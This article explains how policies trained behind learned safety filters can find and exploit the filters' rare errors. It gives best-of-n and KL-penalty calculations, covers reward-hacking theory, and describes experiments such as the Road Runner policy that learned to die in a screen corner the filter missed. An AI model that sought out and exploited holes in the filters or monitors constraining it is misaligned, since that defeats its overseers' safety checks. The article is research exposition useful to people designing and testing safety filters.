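# Learned safety filters under search pressure from the policy they constrain

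## What a learned safety filter does and who searches for its errors

A learned safety filter is a trained model that checks each action or output proposed by another system, called the policy, and blocks or replaces the ones it judges unsafe. Developers optimize the policy for a reward. Engineers put such filters between a policy and a robot's motors, and AI companies put them between a language model and its users. A filter that learns from examples makes mistakes, and some of these are holes, meaning unsafe actions that the filter passes.

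Policies are often trained with the safety filter in place, which makes holes in the filter matter more than they would for a fixed policy. Training tries many actions and reinforces those that earn high reward, so if exploiting a hole earns high reward, the policy can learn to do it. Developers would like to find the holes first, and one candidate method is fuzzing, a kind of automated testing that generates very many cases and records the failures.

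### One action through the filter

The video game Pong is simple enough to show all the parts. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a policy to play it behind a filter. The state is the situation at one moment, here the picture on the screen. The actions are the available moves, such as paddle up or paddle down. After each action the game moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that depends on who wins the point. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts this rule by trial and error. It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

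r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Saunders and colleagues then added a rule to Pong that put the area near the bottom of the screen off limits, so that breaking it could serve as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

Suppose the paddle is just above the forbidden area and the policy proposes "Down". The filter uses the screen and the proposed action to compute a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that a human overseer would probably have blocked the move. If the score is below a threshold, "Down" goes to the game unchanged. If it is above the threshold, the filter replaces the action, always with "Up" in Pong, and the policy receives a penalty instead of its normal reward, so that training discourages the attempt.

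Saunders and colleagues also used a version of the filter that rejects an action and makes the policy choose again. This version never blocks the action with the lowest danger score, so that the policy always has a move, but this lets a bad action through when every option is bad.

The penalty is also optional. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the policy whatever reward the substitute action earns. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so proposing an action has the consequences of whichever action the filter lets through. Their perfect filter always returns a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe. They prove that a policy that starts in a safe state and trains behind such a filter never fails and can still reach the long-run performance of the best safe policy. A learned filter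 is not perfect in this sense, because it can have holes that let unsafe actions through and can block safe actions unnecessarily.

### Where the filter's idea of "unsafe" comes from

In Pong, two of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked moves into the forbidden area. They stored each state and action with a label for whether they had blocked the action, then trained a small image classifier to reproduce their decisions. "Unsafe" here means whatever the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, and nobody has to write a definition.

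The four hours of labeling produced only 120 examples of catastrophic moves. About one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and each observation took 0.8 seconds to label. Once the policy had learned to avoid the forbidden area, the rate was closer to one in 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. So a filter of this type learns mostly from mistakes the policy makes early in training, but has to keep constraining the policy after it has become much more skilled.

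Robotics adds a difficulty, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one meter from a curb, where braking cannot stop it in time. A useful filter has to block the action that leads into such a state, so it needs some kind of forecast.

A safety critic is a learned function that supplies one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs on a simple signal: whether the robot has fallen over, or dropped the object it was holding. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) should satisfy

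Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The risk of an action is then the discounted risk of whatever comes after it. The filter rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. One complication is that the risk depends on who acts next: a careful step looks dangerous if a reckless policy takes the following one. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore estimate the risk for policies that the critic itself constrains, which also ties the estimates to the policies that were around during training.

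In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a shorter forecast for a four-legged robot. They label a state safe if the robot gets through a fixed number of further steps without a failure that ends the run. As in Pong, failures become rare as the policy improves, so they keep old failures in a separate store to prevent the critic from forgetting them. Their filter is differentiable, meaning that training can compute how a small change in the policy's proposed action would change the filter's response.

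A control barrier function does a similar job with a different kind of score. It is a function h of the state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, so here a high score means safe. The filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the filter looks for the smallest correction that satisfies it.

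Engineers traditionally write h by hand. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues learn it for a simulated race car in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026). To label a state, they simulate 22 emergency maneuvers, such as hard braking or a full-throttle swerve, and call the state safe if at least one of them keeps the car clear for 1.5 seconds. A simpler label would depend only on whether the car is touching an obstacle. Among states where the car is clear of the obstacle, the two labels disagree on 0.34% below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s.

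*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its language models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The developers write a list of permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. "Unsafe" means belonging to a forbidden category. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train the filter on them. After every token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

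Cutting off an answer is a crude substitute action. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes a method closer to the robot filters, in which the system changes a risky sentence before the user reads it, for example by specifying a microwave-safe bowl. Some deployments use a learned monitor, a trained model that flags unsafe behavior but does not necessarily stop it. A monitor can miss unsafe behavior in the same way a learned filter can.

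### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false negative, or hole, is an unsafe case that the filter passes. A false positive is a safe case that it blocks. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe cases that the filter passes, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it blocks. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The counts below are invented, for a filter that checks 1,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe.

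| Block if the danger score is above | Unsafe actions passed (of 100) | Safe actions blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 180 |

Where to put the threshold depends on which error does more harm. Saunders and colleagues wanted no false negatives, so their method starts with a very low threshold and raises it only until the policy can learn the game. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds for their first comparisons so that the filters refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. This roughly fixes the false positive rate but sets no limit on the false negative rate. Developers have more reason to limit false positives when a product has many ordinary users. The system of Sharma and colleagues added 0.38 percentage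 points to the refusal rate on real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues treat that as an obstacle to deployment and bring the rate down to 0.05%.

Making a robot more cautious lowers its performance. Sue and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal ran through a forbidden zone. Without the filter, the car averaged a return of 46.38 and stayed safe in under 2% of episodes. With the filter, it stayed safe in every episode, but its average return fell to 7.08. In theory, the right threshold for the filter is zero, but on a real soft robotic arm they had to raise it to 90 because the simulator they had trained in was off by about 15 degrees.

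Vamsi and colleagues report only how a safety margin affects false negatives. With no margin, their obstacle filter scored 1.70% of unsafe test states as safe. A margin of 0.1 cut this to 0.076%, and a margin of 0.2 cut it to 0.00%, so they chose 0.2. In the races that followed, the filtered car had no accidents in 400 runs with a good planner driving, but it still had four with a simpler learned controller.

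### What a low error rate on held-out data covers

That 0.00% comes from held-out data, meaning labeled examples that the developers keep out of training and use only for testing. The quantity it estimates is

P(filter passes x | x is unsafe), for x drawn from a distribution D

and D is whatever process produced the held-out examples. With a different D, the same filter has a different false negative rate. A controller on a race track visits its own selection of states, which need not look like the test sample. (The four accidents may have another cause, since this filter can relax the barrier condition when it cannot satisfy it. Either way, the 0.00% did not rule them out.)

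A language-model filter's error rate can change a lot when its inputs change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the filter Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 85.3% of a full test set but on only 33.8% of new prompts that did not come from public datasets. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, describes a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the competition's test data.

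*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied the problem more systematically, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. Ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training. This gap arose partly because the classifiers had learned features that identify the dataset but are only weakly related to whether a prompt is malicious.

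These scores mix false negatives with false positives, so they do not show how many more false negatives appeared. The prompts also came from a different source and were not optimized against the filter being tested. Saunders and colleagues point out that a filter's job differs from standard classification because the policy's actions keep changing as it learns. An error rate measured on the early policy's actions is therefore weak evidence about the error rate on the later policy's actions.

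### Who goes looking

The three processes that produce cases beyond the held-out sample are fuzzing, red-teaming, and the policy's own training. In red-teaming, people or models deliberately try to make a system fail. Fuzzers and red teams report the cases they find to the developer, while training builds them into the policy.

Training optimizes a policy only for reward, so the policy finds an error in the filter only if it happens to try an action that exposes it, and it keeps exploiting the error only if doing so increases reward. The policy usually learns about the filter only from what happens to the actions it proposes, but it proposes millions of them. Saunders and colleagues ran their policies behind the filter for 12 to 24 hours at full game speed, and in one game, Road Runner, that was long enough for the policy to find an error that increased its reward.

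A fuzzer searches for as many or as varied failures as possible. It typically needs only to run the system and observe the result, though it sometimes has partial information about the internals. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested fuzzers on policies rather than filters and gave each method 12 hours. In that time, the fastest fuzzer ran about 450,000 tests on a toy problem with a car on a hill, but none ran as many as 2,400 in a realistic driving simulator.

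A red team tries to get a specific forbidden result, such as full answers to a set list of weapons questions. Red teams that test chatbots generally work from outside, sending prompts and reading the replies. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, offered up to $15,000, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours. Cunningham and colleagues also count queries, and one of their systems received 695,000.

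## How optimization makes rare filter errors common

A filter that passes almost no unsafe actions in testing can later pass them constantly, because optimization changes which actions the policy proposes. How often this happens depends on how rare the unsafe actions it misses are at the start, how much extra reward they earn, and how hard the optimizer searches. Two simple models of an optimizer are enough to quantify this effect.

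### How rare a hole is at the start

The base distribution is the distribution of actions that the policy proposes before the optimization in question. Of the actions that the filter passes, let q be the share that lie in a hole:

q = P(unsafe) × false negative rate / P(pass)

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the filter passes one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and it blocks few safe ones, so that P(pass) is close to 1. Then q, the share of passed actions that are unsafe, is about 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Someone who inspected 10,000 passed actions by hand would have about a 1% chance of seeing an unsafe one.

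The fraction of passed proposals that are unsafe, q, depends on the policy as well as the filter. If 90% of proposals were unsafe, and the filter passed 0.1% of those and all of the safe ones, q would be 0.0009/0.1009, or about one in 112.

Asking for new proposals until one passes leaves the hole's share of accepted actions at q, because each accepted action is a fresh draw from the same distribution of passed actions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines systems that regenerate an answer until an imperfect checker accepts it, and argues that more compute cannot separate the wrong answers that pass from the right ones. The hole's share rises when something favors the hole over other passed actions, as reward can.

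### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling draws n actions and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose all n have passed the filter, and the hole holds the highest reward of all. The optimizer then picks the hole whenever at least one sample lands in it. A single sample misses with probability 1 − q, and all n miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so

P(hole selected) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

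With q at one in a million, this gives:

| Samples (n) | Chance of selecting the hole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

The filter is the same in every row. The risk becomes serious once n is around 1/q, so a filter with a tenth of the false negative rate can withstand about ten times as many samples.

Only the rank of the hole's score matters here, not the size of its advantage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs. Two have a base probability of 49% each and the third has 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward function scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores look informative on the base distribution because the better of the two common outputs gets the higher score and the third output rarely appears. But the worst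 output has the highest score, by 0.02. By the formula above, the highest-scoring of 10 samples is the worst output 18% of the time, and with 100 samples this rises to 87%.

In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The optimizer picks the sample with the highest proxy reward, which it can measure, rather than the highest true reward. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. If rare unsafe actions get the highest proxy rewards, the true reward tends to rise and then fall, because the optimizer mostly picks better safe actions when n is small and picks the unsafe ones when n is large.

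Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage. Their measure is regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with a good reference policy. Leaving out constants and taking the maximum reward as 1, the regret is at most

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

where N is the number of samples, C measures how well the base distribution covers good responses, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base distribution. The first term shrinks as more samples turn up better responses. The second grows as more samples turn up errors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where regret really does grow at about this rate, so a cleverer proof could not remove the second term. The damage in those cases comes from improbable responses that appear only when N is large.

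The bound can be loose for any particular hole. If the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million hole by 1 and is right everywhere else, then ε² is one-millionth. At N = 10,000, the second term is 0.1, but the actual probability of picking the hole is 0.01.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the base distribution

Developers who train language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. The policy then maximizes

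expected reward − β · KL(new policy, base distribution)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. A small β means a weak penalty. The solution has a well-known form, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take as their starting point. Each output's new probability is proportional to

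(base probability) · e^(reward/β)

Now give every safe passed action the reward r and every action in the hole the reward r + Δ. The safe actions have a total weight of (1 − q) · e^(r/β), and the hole has q · e^((r + Δ)/β). Dividing the hole's weight by the sum of the two cancels e^(r/β) and leaves

share in the hole = q · e^(Δ/β) / (1 − q + q · e^(Δ/β))

With q again at one in a million:

| Δ/β | Share of actions in the hole |
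|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 18 | 98.5% |

More than half of the policy's actions fall in the hole when Δ/β exceeds ln(1/q), which is 13.8 here. This share rises abruptly as β falls. If the hole's advantage Δ is 0.7, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share from 0.11% to 55%.

Improving the filter also helps less than it does against best-of-n. Cutting the false negative rate by a factor of ten raises the critical value of Δ/β by only ln(10), or 2.3. But the size of the advantage now matters. In the three-output example, the bad output's advantage is so small that β must fall below about 0.006 before the policy produces it more often than the best one.

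A real filter probably has many holes with different rewards, and each contributes its own q · e^(Δ/β) to the total. A hole that is far rarer than the others can therefore contribute most of the total if its reward is high enough. Whether this happens depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no more true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can make true value arbitrarily high.

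Although the two reward models they sampled looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when both the goal and the error are light-tailed, and they give an example with heavy-tailed error in which too much optimization lowers the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a middle case, in which further optimization of the proxy stops helping.

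Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, but the takeover in the table can still happen because Δ/β can reach 14 if β is small.

### When the hole stays rare

If the hole earns no extra reward, Δ is zero and the formula gives q, so a one-in-a-million hole stays at one in a million however weak the penalty. If unsafe actions earn less than safe ones, the share falls below q. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a language model against deliberately flawed checkers and computed the true reward exactly. Flaws that didn't change the ranking of outputs did no harm, but the model learned to exploit checkers that overrated padded explanations, which it could easily produce.

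This condition probably won't help safety filters very often, because developers tend to need a filter where unsafe behavior increases reward, as it did for Sue and colleagues' simulated car.

Equal reward is also less protective in real training than in the formula, which describes the ideal end point. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to the rest. Correct outputs and wrongly accepted ones therefore earn the same. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which changing the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of wrongly accepted, correct and rejected outputs. The wrongly accepted share q grows exactly when

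(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so a hole that is spreading tends to spread faster. When q is one in a million, the second term is nearly zero, so a rare hole's early growth depends on the first term.

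A hole also stays rare if exploration never reaches it. Best-of-n with 10,000 samples misses the example hole 99% of the time. Training that samples a million actions from the unchanged base distribution would still have a 37% chance of never trying it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, for a simple class of policies trained by following the exact gradient, so that even outputs nobody samples affect the update. If the proxy reward is wrong only on a set of outputs with a low enough starting probability, the policy stays within a distance δ of the one that the true reward would have produced, up to training time T. The starting probability has to be at most

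2δ / (D · e^(10B²T))

where D is the largest reward error and B is a bound on the size of the features describing each output. The guarantee runs out quickly. With D and B both 1 and a tolerance δ of 0.01, a starting probability of one in a million is low enough only until T is about 1. Making the hole ten times rarer extends this by 0.23.

The rarity of a filter error mostly just delays its exploitation, and the length of the delay depends on whether training can lead the policy to it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by making an arithmetic checker accept any answer that contained a chosen phrase. Phrases that were rare at the start tended to fade if they accompanied wrong answers, but spread if they accompanied correct ones, because training reinforced the phrase along with the correct answer. In another test, performance collapsed even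 though the checker had wrongly accepted very few outputs at the start.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same view of error rates in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, because no particular behavior triggers them and so the policy has nothing to repeat. A deterministic filter gives the same verdict every time it sees the same action, which makes its holes learnable. (A random error in a safety filter can of course still let a dangerous action through.)

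The remaining protection is weak optimization, which in the two models above means keeping n well below 1/q, or Δ/β well below ln(1/q). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version called "Goldilocks' law". A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, but a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the status quo even with a crude proxy. Developers who rely on weak optimization give up some performance, and they need a rough estimate of q to know how much optimization is safe.

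### What a penalty for blocked attempts teaches

Many developers penalize the policy when the filter blocks it, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. The penalty depends on whether the filter blocks an action, not on whether the action is unsafe, so it also rewards finding unsafe actions that the filter does not block.

Suppose a robot's safe route earns a reward of 10 and a forbidden shortcut earns 20. The shortcut has 1,000 variants, and the filter blocks 999 of them. If a blocked attempt sends the robot along the safe route, a randomly chosen shortcut earns 10.01 on average. The robot loses nothing by continuing to try shortcuts, and may eventually find the one that works. If a blocked attempt instead earns −5, a random shortcut earns about −4.98 on average, so the robot soon stops trying them and is less likely to find the one that works, as the developers intended. But the difference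 in reward between the unblocked variant and a blocked one has grown from 10 to 25, so a robot that does find the unblocked variant while trying shortcuts has a stronger incentive to switch to it.

Moya and colleagues do not study penalties for blocked attempts, but their mathematics implies that such a penalty would speed up any growth in the share of outputs that are wrongly accepted. In their setting, the reward gradient points directly away from rejected outputs and contains no information about which accepted outputs are correct. If p is the probability of acceptance, adding a penalty c for rejection changes the expected reward from p to (1 + c)p − c. This multiplies the gradient by 1 + c without changing its direction, so the policy moves away from rejected outputs faster.

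Whether the penalty suppresses the hole along with the blocked actions depends partly on how the policy generalizes. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so training on one situation also affects its behavior in others. Li and colleagues studied this with a small network trained on 64 multiplication problems and a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. Rejections on other problems tended to push down the probability of a wrong answer that the checker accepted on only a few, while training pushed up the probability of one accepted on most problems. Whether the probability rose or fell overall also depended on the size of the training steps. By analogy, a penalty should work best against a hole surrounded by similar actions that the filter blocks, and worst against a type of unsafe action that the filter misses almost everywhere.

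Optimization can make rare filter errors common even when the policy doesn't represent that a filter exists, let alone intend to deceive it. Best-of-n, for example, only selects the highest-scoring sample. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier work on proxies as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure, and that this gap comes from the proxy rather than the optimizer's intent.

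Developers also cannot rely on the training record to reveal the filter's errors. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients looks statistically the same whether the accepted outputs are all correct or include errors. To tell the two cases apart, developers need outside information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted outputs.

### Why low error in training does not bound the loss

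The general theory of this problem is about learned reward functions, but it also applies to a filter if the filter's verdict is treated as part of the reward. The learned reward then exceeds the true reward whenever the filter wrongly accepts an unsafe action, because it doesn't subtract the harm the action does.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. The difference between a policy's learned reward and its true reward is at most

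√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error in training)

where χ² measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the distribution used to train the reward model. Before any optimization the first factor is 1.

Suppose the learned reward is too high by 1 in the one-in-a-million hole and exact everywhere else. The root mean squared error on passed base actions is √q, or 0.001. At Δ/β = 14, the policy puts 55% of its actions in the hole, and the first factor rises to about 546. The bound is then 0.55, which equals the true error because the learned reward overrates 55% of the policy's actions by 1.

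The bound is useful only to someone who knows how far the policy will move. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and four colleagues, asks what low training error guarantees without that knowledge. Lukas Fluri set out the main results in a post on the forum LessWrong. The paper measures regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. It defines a training distribution as safe, for a given error ε and regret limit L, if two conditions always guarantee regret below L:

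- the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most ε on average over the training distribution, as a fraction of the true reward's range
- the policy is optimal for the learned reward

A training distribution fails this test if some policy has regret of at least L and its states and actions have a combined probability below ε. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on that policy's states and actions, which it gives a very high reward. The average error stays below ε because those states and actions are so rare, but the bad policy is optimal under this model. With ε at 0.001, a bad policy easily meets the condition if it stays within a region that has a one-in-a-million probability in training.

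There is a positive result too. If the training distribution gives every state and action some probability, a small enough ε does guarantee low regret. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · m · L

where γ is the discount factor, a policy's return is its expected discounted reward, and m is the smallest probability that any state-action pair has in training. The range of returns is at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ. So if m is one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, this condition requires an average error below about 0.00000007. The paper shows that the bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. In a realistic system the rarest action is likely to be far rarer than one in a million.

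More varied training data does not always solve the problem. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no states and actions, no training distribution is safe, because the states and actions of at least one policy must have a total probability of ε or less. At ε = 0.001, a thousand such policies are enough. Fluri argues that chatbots may come close to this condition because harmful answers can take so many forms, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. An answer like that would be very rare in training, so a reward model could score it highly with almost no effect on its average error.

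A KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference model, does not restore the guarantee. The paper proves this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model learns from people's comparisons between answers. The training distribution is still unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad answer is improbable enough under the reference model. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition, since they give most possible answers a tiny probability.

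These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough for a distribution to count as unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. The definition also assumes that the policy fully optimizes the learned reward, which may not happen in real training. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and expects the same of reward learning. He leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mechanism.

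## What happened when policies were trained behind learned filters

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues trained policies behind learned filters in three Atari games. The filters stopped every forbidden action in two of the games. In the third, the policy found forbidden actions that the filter failed to block and used them to earn reward. Later experiments have mostly studied one part of this process at a time, such as the filter's errors or the effect of the reward, and some had good outcomes.

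### Three Atari games

Each of three games had an event that stood in for a catastrophe. In Pong, it was entering the forbidden area. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots aliens from behind defensive barriers, it was shooting the barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on Level 1. A player can avoid all three at the last moment, so the human overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

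In each game, a person blocked actions for the first 4.5 hours, and then the trained filter, or "Blocker", took over. Policies with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the policies trained behind the Blocker caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues then tried the Pong Blocker on other policies, including some with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one first trained in a modified game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden area. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in these tests. The last test shows that it could handle a policy that started with a strong habit of unsafe moves. It is a weaker test of search pressure, because the reward for entering the area came from the earlier training.

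Penalties alone worked less well than blocking. In comparison runs, the policy was penalized for each catastrophe after the human phase but not blocked, and it never completely stopped causing them in any of the three games. In Pong, the policy kept forgetting what to avoid. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. With the Blocker in place, it attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. This fell to 0.003 when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning, and to zero when the policy also always took its most probable action. So a filter has to keep blocking unsafe attempts for as long as training continues, even in a game where they bring no reward.

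In Road Runner, too, deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, 800 times the 20,000 in the Blocker's training set, the death rate had climbed almost to that of a policy with no oversight. Videos showed the bird moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed these deaths because the top of the screen looks different from other positions.

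The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in those 20,000 frames, then retrained the Blocker. Average deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for a policy with no oversight. The retrained Blocker therefore cut the death rate to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still let through about 100 deaths per million frames. The 0.002 average includes the early period, when deaths were rare, so it understates how badly the first Blocker was doing by the end.

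### Why dying earned more

Road Runner gives points for eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. A policy that finishes Level 1 moves on to Level 2, which takes a long time to learn and earns it fewer points until then. If the bird dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of that level, where the policy has already learned to score. Researchers had seen unfiltered policies learn this trick and called it the "Score Exploit". The Blocker stopped the usual version but allowed the one in the corner, so the policy collected the extra points without incurring the penalty for a blocked action.

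In the same run, the death rate spiked a few times before the policy found the corner, so the Blocker was missing other deaths too. Reward tended to fall during these spikes, and the policy did not settle on those ways of dying. This matches the models of optimization, in which the policy abandons a hole in the filter that lowers its reward and keeps one that raises it.

Pong's normal rules give no reward for being near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, a player could shoot a gap through the barriers and attack from behind it, but the policies did not appear to use this strategy. The forbidden acts in these two games were also simple enough for a network to learn from a small training set, while the deaths in Road Runner were more varied. Road Runner therefore had a stronger incentive for the policy and a harder task for the filter, and the experiment cannot show how much each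 contributed. The label repair shows that the filter's quality mattered a great deal, since dying at the right moment was worth just as much after the repair.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) made the opposite comparison in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, keeping the filter fixed and changing the reward. Their experiment used selection rather than training. For each of 714 prompts, mostly harmful requests, they sampled 256 answers from a language model and discarded those that a safety classifier rejected. A reward model then picked the best remaining answer, and a second classifier judged whether that answer was unsafe.

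With a single sample, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. Choosing the best of 256 raised this to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another, although the filter and the candidate answers were the same. In about 1.6% of cases, every answer that passed was unsafe, so the reward model had no safe option. All of the difference came from cases where it could have chosen a safe answer. (The second classifier makes mistakes too, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.)

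These changes are small compared with those in Wachi and colleagues' artificial example, where the reward model's errors were five times as large on unsafe outputs as on safe ones. There the unsafe share rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Reinforcement learning is a search that adapts to earlier scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this kind of search could amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they did not test an adaptive search.

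### Language models tuned to pass a classifier

The policy in Road Runner failed in an unusual way. A policy might also get past a filter by changing an unsafe output just enough to pass. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that developers often cause this when they tune a language model to avoid being flagged by its safety classifier.

The classifier gives each answer a score, its estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe, and blocks the answer if the score reaches a threshold called the decision boundary. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and training rewards the model for passing. Answers with scores of 0.01 and 0.49 both pass, but the model may need to change less to produce the one at 0.49. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 49% of the answers at 0.49 are unsafe.

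Ball and Haupt make the case by working out what an answer is worth to everyone affected:

- u − t if the filter shows it, where u is its usefulness and t is the expected harm
- −λ(1 − t) if the filter blocks it, where λ is the cost of withholding a safe answer

If u is the same for every answer, this value falls as t rises toward the threshold. Above the threshold it rises with t, because a blocked answer is less likely to be safe. The least valuable answers are therefore close to the threshold, where the filter is most likely to pass unsafe answers and block safe ones.

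The proposed remedy, Boundary Guidance, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of u + t when t is at least 0.5 and u − t otherwise, where u comes from a separate reward model and t from the classifier. The policy gets a higher reward for answers that the classifier confidently labels as safe or unsafe.

Ball and Haupt tuned four open models on 7,880 prompts, which included ordinary requests, harmful questions and attempts to get around safety training. A language model then graded the filtered systems on 1,000 other prompts, scoring harm from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4.

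| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

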